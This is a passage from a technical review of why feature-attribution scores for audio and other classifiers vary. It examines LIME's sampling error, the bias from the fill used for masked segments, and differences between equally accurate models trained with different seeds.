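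The estimation error and the error added by the fill end up in the same score. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) list instability among the method's five main problems. They point out that someone who sees the scores change cannot tell whether the method or the model is responsible.

### The error in a LIME weight

Let $N$ now be the number of masks and $d$ the number of segments, and suppose that each mask keeps each segment with probability one half. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, prove that LIME's coefficients approach fixed values as $N$ grows. If all masks have equal weight, the limit for segment $j$ is

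$$\phi_j = 2\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_z)\mid z_j = 1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_z)\big]\Big)$$

This equals the average output with the segment present minus the average output with it masked. That difference was 0.002 for each of ten interchangeable cues.

With a finite number of masks, the estimate misses this limit by a random amount. To see how much, split the model's output into a linear part and a remainder:

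$$f(x_z) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j z_j + r(z)$$

The remainder $r(z)$ comes from interactions between segments, such as a vowel that matters only when the next one is missing. It is not random, because the same mask always gives the same output, but each run of LIME draws different masks and therefore different remainders. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of $r(z)$ over all masks. The on-off variable $z_j$ has a variance of 1/4, and the usual formula for a regression coefficient gives

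$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_j) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{N \times 1/4} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}$$

The formula assumes that $N$ is much larger than $d$. As $N$ approaches $d$, the variance rises to roughly $4\sigma^2/(N-d)$. With fewer masks than coefficients, the data no longer determine a unique fit, so the penalty on large coefficients determines which fit is chosen. For a perfectly additive model, $\sigma$ is zero and slightly more than $d$ masks are enough to recover every weight exactly.

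Now suppose that the whole recording adds $\Delta$ to the output and that the segments contribute about equally. Each one has an effect of $\Delta/d$, and the standard error is $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. The two are equal when

$$N \approx \frac{4d^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The table applies this to a five-second recording with $\sigma = 0.1\Delta$.

| | 500 segments of 10 ms | 20 segments of 250 ms |
|---|---|---|
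| Average effect of one segment | $0.002\Delta$ | $0.05\Delta$ |
| Masks for a standard error as large as this effect | 10,000 | 16 |
| Masks for a standard error one third as large | 90,000 | 144 |
| Masks needed for a unique fit | 501 | 21 |

With 20 segments, the formula gives 16 model runs, which is too few for a unique fit, so the more accurate version applies and gives about 36. With 500 segments, a researcher needs hundreds of times as many runs just to make the error as small as the effect.

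Even then, the ranking of segments is poor. If the spread of the segments' true effects is about as large as their average, the errors with 10,000 masks vary as much as the true effects do. Two runs of LIME on the same model with different seeds would have an inter-seed agreement (ISA) of about 0.44. With 40,000 masks, it would be about 0.65.

### Why short segments change the masks too

The comparison assumes that $\sigma$ is the same for short and long segments, but $\sigma$ may shrink as segments get shorter. When a mask keeps each of 20 segments with probability one half, about 95% of masks keep between 30% and 70% of the recording (6 to 14 segments). With 500 segments, about 95% keep between 46% and 54%. The masked recordings are then more alike, so the outputs may vary less. If $\sigma$ falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, the required number of masks grows with $d$ instead of $d^2$,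 from 16 to 400 in this example. The minimum number of masks for a unique fit would then be the stricter condition. An analyst can estimate $\sigma$ from the errors of LIME's linear fit.

A narrower range of outputs does not necessarily improve explanations. In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) divided a photograph of a hyena into 50, 100, 150 and 200 segments and ran LIME with 1,000 masks each time. With more segments, the outputs for the masked images varied less, and LIME's weights became smaller and more alike. The results are averages of ten runs, so the weights probably flattened mainly because half-masked images had become so similar, and less because of sampling error.

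LIME gives more weight to masks that are close to the original, but with 500 segments it samples almost none. Under the default settings that Garreau and Mardaoui describe, a mask that keeps 46% of the segments has a weight of about 0.44 and one that keeps 54% has a weight of about 0.57. The weighting therefore makes little difference, and the simple variance formula is a reasonable approximation.

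Rashid and colleagues propose drawing the number of kept segments evenly from 0 to $d$, which produces many more masks near the original. To keep the estimate unbiased, they multiply the weight of a mask that keeps $i$ segments by

$$\frac{(d+1)\binom{d}{i}}{2^d}$$

They report better explanations for images. But for 500 segments, this correction would give about 95% of the total weight to the 9% of masks that keep close to half the recording, so most of the extra masks would have little effect.

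### How many masks audio researchers use

Music researchers noticed early on that LIME's usual settings were inadequate. *Two-level Explanations in Music Emotion Recognition* (Haunschmid, Chowdhury and Widmer, 2019) divided each spectrogram into about 300 segments. Preliminary tests showed that instability depended on the number of segments, so the paper used 50,000 masks instead of LIME's default of 1,000. *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (Praher, Prinz and colleagues, 2021) used only 20 segments and found 8,192 masks sufficient for stable results.

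Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, measured how the number of masks affects the stability of explanations. They used SoundLIME, a version of LIME for audio, to explain a network that detects singing in excerpts of about 1.6 seconds, each divided into ten segments. They ran the method five times on each excerpt and counted how many different segments appeared in the top three across the runs. A perfectly stable method would give three. On 400 excerpts from one collection of songs, the median fell to four only with at least 50,000 masks, and results from a second collection were similar. They used 70,000 masks in their later experiments.

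The next table shows the ratio of a segment's average effect to its standard error in these studies, assuming $\sigma$ is again $0.1\Delta$.

| Study | Segments | Masks | Effect divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haunschmid and colleagues (2019) | about 300 | 50,000 | 3.7 |
| The same, with the default number of masks | about 300 | 1,000 | 0.4 |
| Praher and colleagues | 20 | 8,192 | 23 |
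| Mishra and colleagues | 10 | 70,000 | 132 |

The first two rows suggest why the default was not enough for 300 segments. The last row fits the formula less well, since with a ratio of 132 the ranking should have been stable with far fewer masks. Either interactions between segments in the singing detector were much stronger than the assumed $\sigma$, or several segments had nearly equal effects, so a tiny error could change which one came third. An earlier study of a version of the same detector found 5,000 masks sufficient on 80 excerpts, so a number that works for one model and set of recordings may not work for another.

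Ten segments allow only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different masks, so it would have been simpler to run the model once on each. That would have removed the sampling error completely and taken about 2% as many runs as 50,000 random masks.

The experiment by Shen and colleagues uses 300 segments for a three-second waveform. With $\sigma = 0.1\Delta$ again, LIME would need about 3,900 masks to make the error no larger than the average effect. Captum's default for both LIME and *KernelShap* is only 25 masks.

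### Small samples in work on audio-language models

Sampling is especially compute-intensive for large models that answer questions about recordings, so researchers use fewer runs. *TRACE*, from October 2026, divides ten-second recordings into 20 windows and allows 200 runs of the model per explanation. One random ordering takes 41 runs, because the program masks the windows one by one and then restores them, so 200 runs cover just under five orderings. Each window's Shapley value is the average of about ten measured effects. If these were independent with a standard deviation of $s$, the error would be about $0.3s$.

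*TRACE* therefore draws conclusions only from averages over thousands of questions, not from single explanations. If two models differ by less than about 0.05 in the share of attribution that falls on the relevant sound, it does not interpret the difference. It does not measure how much the scores vary between repeated runs.

Averaging over many recordings removes random error from the scores themselves, but not always from statistics computed from them. One of the measures in *TRACE* is the share of all positive scores that falls on the relevant sound. Suppose that this sound occupies 4 of the 20 windows, that each of those has a true score of 1, and that the other 16 have true scores of 0. The correct share is 100%. Now add normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. About half of the irrelevant windows get positive scores by chance, with an average contribution of 0.40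 over all 16, while the relevant windows contribute 1.08 each. The expected totals give a share of

$$\frac{4 \times 1.08}{4 \times 1.08 + 16 \times 0.40} \approx 0.40$$

Sampling more orderings for each recording would move this wrong value toward 100%, whereas adding recordings would only make the estimate of it more precise. These errors also make models look more alike. Sampling error may explain some of the similarity in *TRACE*, where the average share ranged only from 0.26 to 0.31 across five models with accuracies from 55% to 78%.

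*Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (Morais and Fuentes, 2025) used a default setting of 10 random samples for its Shapley values. The method divides the audio into as many windows as there are text tokens (words or pieces of words) in the prompt, so a ten-second clip with a 100-token question has windows of 100 milliseconds. Rewording the question can therefore change the window length, and with it both the size of the effects and the error in measuring them.

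### What counts as an absent sound

Even if the scores stabilize as the number of masks grows, they still measure the effect of replacing a segment with a particular fill. Mishra and colleagues showed in 2020 how much the choice of fill can matter. They filled masked spectrogram segments with zeros, the lowest value in the dataset, the lowest value in the excerpt, the excerpt's average, or noise.

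For one excerpt with singing, SoundLIME ranked segments 1, 4 and 3 highest when the fill was zeros, segments 5, 7 and 8 when it was the excerpt's average, and segments 1, 8 and 2 when it was noise. In seven of the first eight excerpts examined, no segment appeared in the top three for all five fills. When the comparison was repeated on 1,800 excerpts, the average gave results closest to those with zeros, while the top three with noise often shared no segment with the top three with zeros. Two random choices of three segments out of ten would share none 29% of the time.

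To separate this effect from sampling error, Mishra and colleagues checked whether 70,000 masks gave stable results for each fill. Four of the five fills did, and they left the fifth, the lowest value in the dataset, out of the larger comparison. Its failure shows that the fill can also affect the sampling error. When the model responds strongly or irregularly to a fill, the remainder $r(z)$ varies more, so the method needs more masks.

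To find out which fill gave the most accurate results, they made excerpts by inserting three segments of singing into seven segments of instrumental music. The detector correctly reported singing in 656 of these excerpts. The table shows how often SoundLIME's top three segments included the inserted ones.

| Fill | All three correct | At least two correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the excerpt | 34% | 84% |
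| Zeros | 24% | 81% |
| Noise | 18% | 80% |
| Lowest value in the excerpt | 7% | 63% |
| Random choice | 0.8% | 18% |

Three of the fills found at least two of the inserted segments about equally often. The choice of fill seemed to matter more in the natural excerpts, most of which contain either singing throughout or none at all, so no three segments stand out. Redundancy can again amplify a measurement error here, because small differences in the response to the fill can decide the ranking.

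The best fill also differs between models and datasets. Praher and colleagues tried filling with zeros, the lowest value and the average on a similar singing detector, and got similar results from all three. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) tested fills on recordings with annotated events and found that noise worked better for drum sounds, while zeros worked better for everyday recordings.

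Two studies that both report filling with zeros may have given their models very different sounds. Zeros in a waveform are silence, but in a log-scaled spectrogram zero can lie in the middle of the range, so filling with zeros can make a quiet passage louder, as Mishra and colleagues point out.

Filling masked segments with the average also has a weakness, because Garreau and Mardaoui's formula implies that a segment resembling the fill gets a weight near zero even when the model relies on it. Suppose a classifier recognises recordings from one studio by a steady background hum. The recording's average spectrum contains the same hum, so masking a segment with it leaves the hum largely intact, and every segment scores close to zero. An engineer checking whether the classifier relies on the hum would miss it. Filling with silence would remove the hum, but the classifier might respond to the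 silence.

### How classifiers respond to the fill

García-Peguinho and colleagues studied these responses in September 2026 with three classifiers trained on AudioSet, a large public collection of labelled sound clips. The classifiers were AST, a transformer, and two versions of PANNs, a convolutional network, one trained with masked spectrograms and one without. The researchers masked blocks of time and frequency in 1,100 clips, 50 from each of 22 classes. They filled the blocks in three ways: with zeros, meaning true silence; with the average strength of each frequency over the clip; and with noise adjusted to the same averages. They used 9,600 masks per clip for each combination of classifier and fill.

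They first replaced the entire clip with each fill. If a fill is neutral, the classifiers should not recognise anything in particular. The table gives the most common top class for each fill, with the average confidence in brackets.

| Classifier | Zeros | Average | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST, trained with masking | Silence (0.61) | Mains hum (0.69) | White noise (0.47) |
| PANNs, trained without masking | Silence (0.33) | Buzzer (0.22) | White noise (0.34) |
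| PANNs, trained with masking | Music (0.19) | Sine wave (0.51) | Static (0.23) |

The average fill holds each frequency at a constant level, so it turns a changing sound into a steady drone. After this fill, AST classified 857 of the 1,100 clips as mains hum, including most clips of frying food. Filling with zeros gives the same result for every clip because nothing of the original remains.

#### Movement along and away from the attribution axis

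García-Peguinho and colleagues next asked what happens when part of the clip remains. Each classifier produces 527 logits, one for each AudioSet class, which they treated as the coordinates of a point. The completely filled clip gives one point and the original clip another, and the straight line between them is the attribution axis. If the output moved steadily along this line as the original sound returned, a single number would describe how far it had moved.

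Let $a$ be the arrow from the filled clip's point to the original's, and $u$ the arrow from the filled clip's point to that of a partly masked clip. The movement along the axis, $\tau$, and the distance from it, $d_\perp$, are

$$\tau = \frac{u \cdot a}{\|a\|^2}, \qquad d_\perp = \|u - \tau a\|$$

For example, suppose a model with two classes, "dog" and "buzzer", gives a clip of a dog the logits (4, 0), the half-masked clip (2, 3) and the filled clip (0, 0). Then $\tau$ is 0.5, as an additive model would predict for half of the clip, but the output is also 3 units away from the axis. The mixture of barking and fill resembles a buzzer more than either does alone. LIME applied to the "dog" logit would use only the 2 and miss the rise in the "buzzer" logit.

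The off-axis part of the displacement was 41% to 53% of the total length for AST and 67% to 77% for the two PANNs networks, depending on the classifier and the fill. Because the squared lengths of the on-axis and off-axis parts add up to the squared total, the length percentages themselves do not sum to 100%. Measured by squared length, the off-axis part accounts for roughly 17% to 59% of the displacement.

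Even a neutral fill could produce off-axis movement, so these figures do not measure contamination by the fill alone. Suppose a clip contains a dog and a person speaking, with logits (4, 4), and the filled clip has logits (0, 0). An ideal removal of the dog alone gives (0, 4), which lies 2.8 units from the axis, or 71% of the total displacement. AudioSet clips often contain several sounds, so some of the off-axis movement probably reflects which sounds remained.

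The direction of the movement is better evidence that the fill plays a part. In the version of PANNs trained without masking, one direction accounted for 32% of the off-axis variation when the fill was zeros, and this direction was nearly the same whether much or little of the clip remained. The pooled clips came from 22 classes, from bagpipes to thunder, so the original sounds alone can't easily explain a shared direction.

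Restoring only 2.5% of the clip also moved AST's logit for the correct class much further than the 2.5% of the way to its original value that an additive model would predict. It moved about 52% of the way with noise as the fill and 36% with the average fill. Redundant evidence could cause the same jump if a small part of the clip is almost enough for recognition, so the result does not show that the fill is responsible. But it does show that a linear fit to half-masked clips can poorly describe how AST responds to small amounts of sound.

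#### Training with masked spectrograms

The two PANNs networks show how training can change the response to a fill. One was trained with SpecAugment, which sets random stretches of time and bands of frequency to zero. The network learns to give the right answer despite these gaps, so a zero fill is no longer unfamiliar.

When the fill was zeros, training with SpecAugment roughly halved how much off-axis movement varied between masks of the same clip, from 14.6 to 7.5. It also greatly reduced off-axis movement when most of the clip was missing. The results for the other two fills hardly changed, as one would expect if the network had learned to ignore zeros in particular. The comparison used only one network of each kind, so ordinary variation between training runs may explain part of the difference.

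SpecAugment made the remaining error harder to correct because the error's main off-axis direction varied more with the amount of sound retained. The average similarity between the directions at different amounts fell from 0.95 to 0.71, where 1 means the same direction. An analyst might estimate and subtract a constant direction, but this simple correction doesn't work when the direction changes with the mask.

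The effect on attribution scores also depends on which masks a method weights most heavily. For both PANNs networks, off-axis movement was greatest when about half of the clip remained. Kernel SHAP gives these masks the least weight, so it may be less affected than LIME. For AST, the movement generally fell as more of the clip remained, which favours LIME because it gives more weight to masks close to the original. This advantage largely disappears with hundreds of segments, because hardly any random masks are close to the original.

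### More masks do not correct the fill

The two errors add up. If $\phi_j$ is the effect that the analyst wants to know, the estimated score is

$$\hat\phi_j = \phi_j + b_j + e_j$$

where $b_j$ is the bias from the fill and $e_j$ is the sampling error, with a variance of about $4\sigma^2/N$. In the example with 500 segments, the average effect is $0.002\Delta$. Suppose that the fill adds a bias of $0.001\Delta$ to one segment. Raising the number of masks from 10,000 to a million reduces the standard error from $0.002\Delta$ to $0.0002\Delta$, but the bias is still half the size of the average effect.

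$b_j$ is a bias only if the analyst wants to know what would happen if the evidence disappeared. A score computed with silence is still correct for that replacement, just as an Integrated Gradients score is correct for its baseline.

Praher and colleagues showed that stable scores can still be misleading. They reversed the singing detector's decision by making tiny changes to recordings, then used LIME to find the segments responsible. As a check, they applied the changes to the original recording only in LIME's top three segments. If those segments were responsible, this should also have reversed the decision. It did so in 21% to 53% of cases, depending on the type of change. Choosing segments by the size of the change usually worked better.

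Sampling error is an unlikely reason, because the chosen number of masks gave stable results. LIME replaced everything in a segment, including the music, whereas the check added only a tiny change. So a segment might matter a lot for the sound as a whole but very little for the change that reversed the decision.

An analyst can check for fill bias by repeating the analysis with another fill, using enough masks that repeated runs with the same fill agree. For example, *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) computes explanations with both zeros and noise. If the top segments differ between fills, the fill matters, but the analyst still doesn't know which result is closer to the truth. If they agree, the two fills could still share a bias.

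Another approach is to remove sounds without filling the gap. *audioLIME* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) split a music recording into parts such as vocals and drums, then mixed only some of them back together. Leaving out the drums gives something close to a normal recording without drums, although the separation can introduce artefacts. *audioLIME* also divided each part into time segments and used 16,384 masks, so the method still had sampling error.

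### When the fill makes models disagree

A bias that stays the same for one model can still lower agreement between separately trained models. If several training runs rely on exactly the same evidence and we ignore sampling error, the scores for run $i$ are $\phi_j + b_{ij}$, where only the bias $b_{ij}$ can differ between runs. ISA depends on the ranking within each run, which gives four cases.

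| | Same bias in every run | Different bias in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Same bias for every segment | No effect on ISA | No effect on ISA |
| Different bias for each segment | Usually raises agreement | Lowers agreement |

Suppose that silencing any segment lowers the logit for "woman" by an extra 0.1 in run A and raises it by 0.1 in run B. Every score then rises by 0.1 in run A and falls by 0.1 in run B, so neither ranking changes. ISA would not reveal that the two runs respond to silence in opposite ways.

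In practice, the response probably depends on the segment. Silencing 10 milliseconds in the middle of a loud vowel creates two abrupt edges, while silencing part of a pause changes almost nothing. If every run responds to these edges in the same way, they will all give loud segments similar extra credit, and their rankings will agree more for a reason unrelated to the evidence. If one run treats the edges as evidence for a woman's voice and another treats them as evidence for a man's, their rankings will agree less.

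Random masks with short segments produce many of these edges. When LIME masks half of 500 segments at random, a five-second recording switches between speech and silence about 250 times. With 20 segments, it switches about ten times. Speech that switches on or off 50 times a second is probably rare in training data, so training does little to determine how a model responds to it. Models from two training runs could agree on every normal recording and still respond differently to the masked ones.

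If the run-specific bias varies between segments as much as the true effects do, ISA will be about 0.44, the same as with sampling error of that size, but using more masks would not raise it as it would with sampling error.

García-Peguinho and colleagues provide some evidence that networks differ in this way. The two versions of PANNs had the same architecture and training data, yet one most often classified zeros as silence and the other as music. But the two versions differed in their use of SpecAugment, so the experiment does not show how much the response to a fill varies when only the training seed changes. The nine speech models may differ less, because they all started from the same pretrained transformer.

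Shen and colleagues' results limit how much either measurement error can explain. Of the four methods they tested, sampling error affects only LIME. A run-specific response to silence could lower agreement for feature ablation, and perhaps for Integrated Gradients through its silent baseline. Neither error can affect Saliency, but its agreement was mostly low too.

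## Fourth explanation: separately trained models rely on different features

Attribution scores may agree poorly between training runs because the models rely on different features. If nine models reach the same answers from different evidence, a faithful attribution method has to give nine different sets of scores, and better gradients, masks or fills would not make them agree. Researchers have found large differences between the explanations of equally accurate models for images, text and tabular data, but they have hardly looked at audio.

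### Equal accuracy without equal evidence

Training a neural network rarely leads to one best solution. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* defines the Rashomon set as all models whose error $L(f)$ on held-out data is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the lowest error $L^*$:

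$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{f : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon\}$$

Some differences between separately trained models don't affect attribution. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the output for any input, so Saliency, Integrated Gradients and feature ablation return the same scores. These methods' scores can differ between two models only if the models compute different functions.

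Suppose a speaker's gender can be detected from two cues, the pitch of the voice ($x_1$) and the resonances of the vocal tract ($x_2$). In every training and test recording, both cues are +1 for women and −1 for men. Model A computes $f = x_1$ and model B computes $f = x_2$. They give the same label for every one of these recordings, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Model A can use only voiced sounds such as vowels, since an "s" has no pitch, while model B can also use the "s". Software that lowers the pitch of a woman's voice without changing its resonances would reverse model A's answer and leave model B's unchanged. The models can therefore behave differently outside the test set, and identical attribution scores would be wrong for at least one of them.

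Near-perfect agreement on labels is weak evidence that two models rely on the same features, because any two highly accurate models will agree on nearly all labels. If each model is right on 99.9% of recordings, they can disagree on at most 0.2%, whatever features they use.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained up to 100 small networks on each of four datasets, three tabular and one of news articles. The networks for each dataset were trained on the same examples in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. Their output probabilities were nearly identical, with an average distance between 0.002 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers compared two networks' attribution scores only for inputs that both put in the same class, and still found very diverse scores in most cases.

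Sampling error is unlikely to explain this. Two of the five methods, saliency and Integrated Gradients, involve no sampling, and the researchers had first checked how many samples each method needed. But they differentiated the probability instead of the logit, so for the two datasets with more than two classes, some of the diversity may reflect which wrong class came second.

### Thirty image networks per setting

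The most detailed measurements come from the 2023 experiment by Woerl and colleagues on convolutional image classifiers. They trained 30 networks of the same design with different random starting weights and computed an attribution map from each network for the same image. At every pixel, they took the mean $\mu_i$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the 30 scores. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the two over the whole image:

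$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\|\sigma\|_2} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \mu_i^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

"Noise" here means any variation between networks, including variation that correctly reflects different evidence. The table gives the range across three network designs (VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet101) for two sets of photographs. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation for a baseline input.

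| Method | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.44–0.56 | 0.44–0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.61–0.74 | 0.58–0.73 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63–0.88 | 0.47–0.72 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.45–0.63 | 0.59–0.98 |
| SHAP | 0.25–0.37 | 0.33–0.42 |
| LIME | 0.61–0.83 | 0.92–1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.61–1.11 | 0.75–1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 0.82–1.59 | 1.37–3.17 |

For input gradients, the variation between networks was about twice as large as the part they had in common. Only Grad-CAM had a common part larger than the variation, mainly when applied to the last layers.

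The ratio also determines how similar the maps of two networks are. If each map is the mean plus independent noise, the expected product of two maps is $\|\mu\|^2$ and the expected squared length of one map is $\|\mu\|^2 + \|\sigma\|^2$. Their cosine similarity is therefore about

$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1 + \mathrm{SNR}^2}$$

For input gradients, this gives 0.16 to 0.26. If the scores are normally distributed around zero, these values correspond to an inter-seed agreement (ISA) of about 0.3, not far above the chance level of 0.2.

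The high values for Grad-CAM call for some caution because the method normally sets negative scores to zero, and scores that are never negative have a positive mean even if they are random. Maps of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29 at each pixel, giving a ratio of 1.7. The results for the two ResNets on Imagenette, 2.4 and 3.2, are clearly higher than this, but the others are not. As a check on the ratio, Woerl and colleagues compared the structure of the maps for four images, and the methods ranked similarly.

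They also compared individual maps. For one photograph of a golf ball, two networks' gradients highlighted areas that hardly overlapped. They chose this example for its large variation, so it doesn't show how often this happens. After looking through many maps, they had the impression that the networks partly focused on different features of the same object, and that the maps also contained varying amounts of background noise.

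Vision transformers can also vary between training seeds. In *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), three image models that differed only in seed showed all three patterns that the paper distinguishes (aligned, inverted and unexplainable).

### Width, depth and nonlinearity

To find out what makes networks differ, Woerl and colleagues trained 20 networks for each of many simple designs on small pictures of clothing. They varied the depth from one to four convolutional layers and the width from 4 to 128 filters, and added or removed ReLU functions and max-pooling.

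The signal-to-noise ratio rose roughly in proportion to the square root of network width and fell with depth. Nonlinearity had the largest effect, since adding either ReLU or max-pooling greatly reduced the ratio. The best results came from the simplest linear networks, for which training is a convex problem. The lowest-loss solutions to a convex problem form one connected region, so training cannot get stuck in separate local minima.

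The attribution method was the plain gradient throughout, which suggests that the differences came from the trained networks. But nonlinearity and depth can also make a single network's gradient erratic, so two networks might respond to the same features of a coat and still have gradients that fluctuate differently from pixel to pixel. Woerl and colleagues consider their results compatible with both amplified numerical noise and different local minima.

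LIME does not use derivatives, yet its ratio was still below 1. However, Woerl and colleagues did not measure LIME's sampling error separately, so the LIME results overstate, by an unknown amount, how much the networks differ.

Higher agreement doesn't prove that models are alike, either. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared an ordinary image classifier with one trained to resist adversarial changes. As they increased the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad, the ordinary classifier's map became up to 1.4 times as similar to the robust classifier's plain gradient. A method that raises ISA by smoothing may therefore be hiding real differences between models.

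### Sources of randomness in training

Networks can also diverge when they start from the same weights. In a separate test with ResNet18, Woerl and colleagues found an average ratio of 0.83 with fixed starting weights and 0.69 with varied ones. By the formula above, fixing the starting weights raises the similarity of two networks' maps from about 0.33 to 0.41. If the mean map stayed the same, this removed only about 30% of the variance, and random choices during training, such as the order of the images, caused the rest. Changing the optimiser had an effect of similar size, with a ratio for ResNet18 on Imagenette of 0.59 with one optimiser and 0.79 with another.

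*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* separated these sources more thoroughly by training 100 networks for each setting, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the examples, or only dropout, which switches off random units during training. One of its five datasets, ISOLET, uses 617 acoustic measurements to describe each recording of a person saying a letter of the alphabet. This is the closest of these experiments to speech, although the inputs are summary measurements and the networks have only two hidden layers.

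On ISOLET and the other tabular datasets, varying the starting weights generally gave lower overlap between top-scored features than varying the order or dropout. The differences were smaller for images, but the image networks had a different architecture, so the cause is unclear. The comparisons include only pairs of models that predict the same class. According to the paper, low overlap is not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms.

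Two studies compared the effects of randomness in training and randomness in the explanation method. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), which used models of students in four online courses, importance scores varied much more when the model's seed changed than when the explainer's seed changed. Hwang and colleagues found that, for SHAP on tabular data, differences between models generally caused more of the variation on the two datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, while the explainer's randomness caused more on the two with about 45,000. More data may leave models less freedom to differ, but the datasets also differed in other ways.

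Models of different kinds disagree most. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP scores for models with identical predictions on 24 tabular datasets. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons, mostly between different families of models, such as decision trees and linear models. Models from the same family agreed strongly. The nine speech models all have the same architecture, which favours agreement, but results for decision trees are a poor guide to how much large transformers vary.

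### Averaging attributions over networks

Averaging the attribution maps of several networks reduces unwanted variation between them. For $n$ independently trained networks, the error of the mean map is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many networks. The signal-to-noise ratio of the average is $\sqrt{n}$ times that of a single network. With 30 networks, a ratio of 0.44 becomes 2.4. Two averages, each over a different group of 30 networks, would then have a similarity of about 0.85, compared with about 0.64 for groups of nine and 0.16 for two single networks.

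Averaging removes only what varies between the networks, so any bias that the fill adds to every model's scores remains.

The average also describes what networks of this design tend to learn from the data, rather than what any one of them relies on. Woerl and colleagues recommend it to researchers who use a classifier to study the world, for example to learn which features of a tissue sample predict a tumour's response to treatment. For this purpose, the peculiarities of a single network are a distraction. But an engineer who has to approve one speech classifier needs to know what that classifier relies on. If it relies on background hum and the other eight training runs don't, averaging divides the hum's score by nine.

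An averaged explanation may not describe any of the models. In the example with pitch and resonance, averaging models A and B gives each cue half of the credit, although neither model uses both. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, found a similar result with real data. She fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, varying the training data and the penalty on large weights. She then simulated 50 researchers who each average the explanations of several models and report the top 50 genes. In 43 cases, the list combined the genes favoured under strong and weak penalties more fully than any of the averaged models did. These models differed in their penalty, not only in a random seed, but the problem can arise whenever equally accurate models fall into groups that rely on different features.

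A different remedy is to average the weights during training, which leaves a single model to explain. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, proposed this for text classifiers after finding that 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds. Averaging the weights reduced the variation in the models' performance by 72% on average.

### Fine-tuning from one checkpoint

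Those who blame the attribution methods can reasonably reply that the speech models should differ from one another much less than networks trained from scratch. The image networks in the main experiment started from unrelated random weights, but all nine speech models started from the same pretrained checkpoint, with a frozen convolutional front end. Their transformers therefore had the same features before fine-tuning.

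The best test of whether a shared checkpoint is enough to make models' explanations agree comes from text. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model, 200 times to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces. The random seed changed only the starting weights of the classification head, the order of the texts and dropout. They explained the models' predictions for two short texts, whose labels the models agreed on, using a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which involves no random sampling. The correlation between different models' explanations was 0.15 for one text and 0.39 for the other. Comparing only the models with the closest accuracy made little difference.

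Some of the explanations gave the highest scores to quite different parts of the text. For one news article, two models' scores were highest on punctuation, conjunctions and other structural elements, while a third's were highest on political actors such as "government" and "European Union".

Networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint can also produce different attributions on images. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, fine-tuned a pretrained network on chest X-rays several times, then trained a simple classifier to tell from the attribution scores which of two networks had produced them. They scored consistency from 0, if the classifier is always right, to 1, if it does no better than chance. Consistency was 0.33 for SHAP and 0.17 for Integrated Gradients, so the classifier picked the right network about 83% and 92% of the time. For support vector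 machines, whose training problem is convex, consistency on handwritten digits was 0.94.

Watson and colleagues conclude that the trained networks are at fault rather than the explanation methods, but their measure is very strict. If one network always gave a slightly higher score to a single pixel in the corner, the classifier could learn to recognise that network, even if both networks ranked all the important pixels identically.

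A follow-up to the CamemBERT study, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026), supports a more mixed conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa 200 times on each of several tasks and selected 100 equally accurate models. In one task, the models had to distinguish ten-word sentences containing "John" from otherwise identical sentences containing "James". LRP scores were almost the same across the models and were high only for the name. Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint can therefore agree very closely when a single word decides the answer.

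In another task, a random word replaced "James", so only the absence of "John" identified the second class. Accuracy was still perfect, but the average correlation between one model's scores and the mean of the others fell to about 0.7 for that class, which corresponds to about 0.5 between two individual models. The models presumably all checked for "John", but their scores differed, probably because no word in the sentence warranted a high score. Agreement can therefore be low even when models rely on essentially the same evidence, which supports the view that the attribution method is at fault.

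These experiments test only the part of the reply about the shared checkpoint. Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint ranged from almost complete agreement to very little, depending on the task and the input. The experiments do not show how much more the models would have differed if trained from scratch. The ResNet18 comparison between fixed and varied starting weights suggests that sharing starting weights modestly reduces the differences, but the fixed weights in that comparison were random rather than pretrained.

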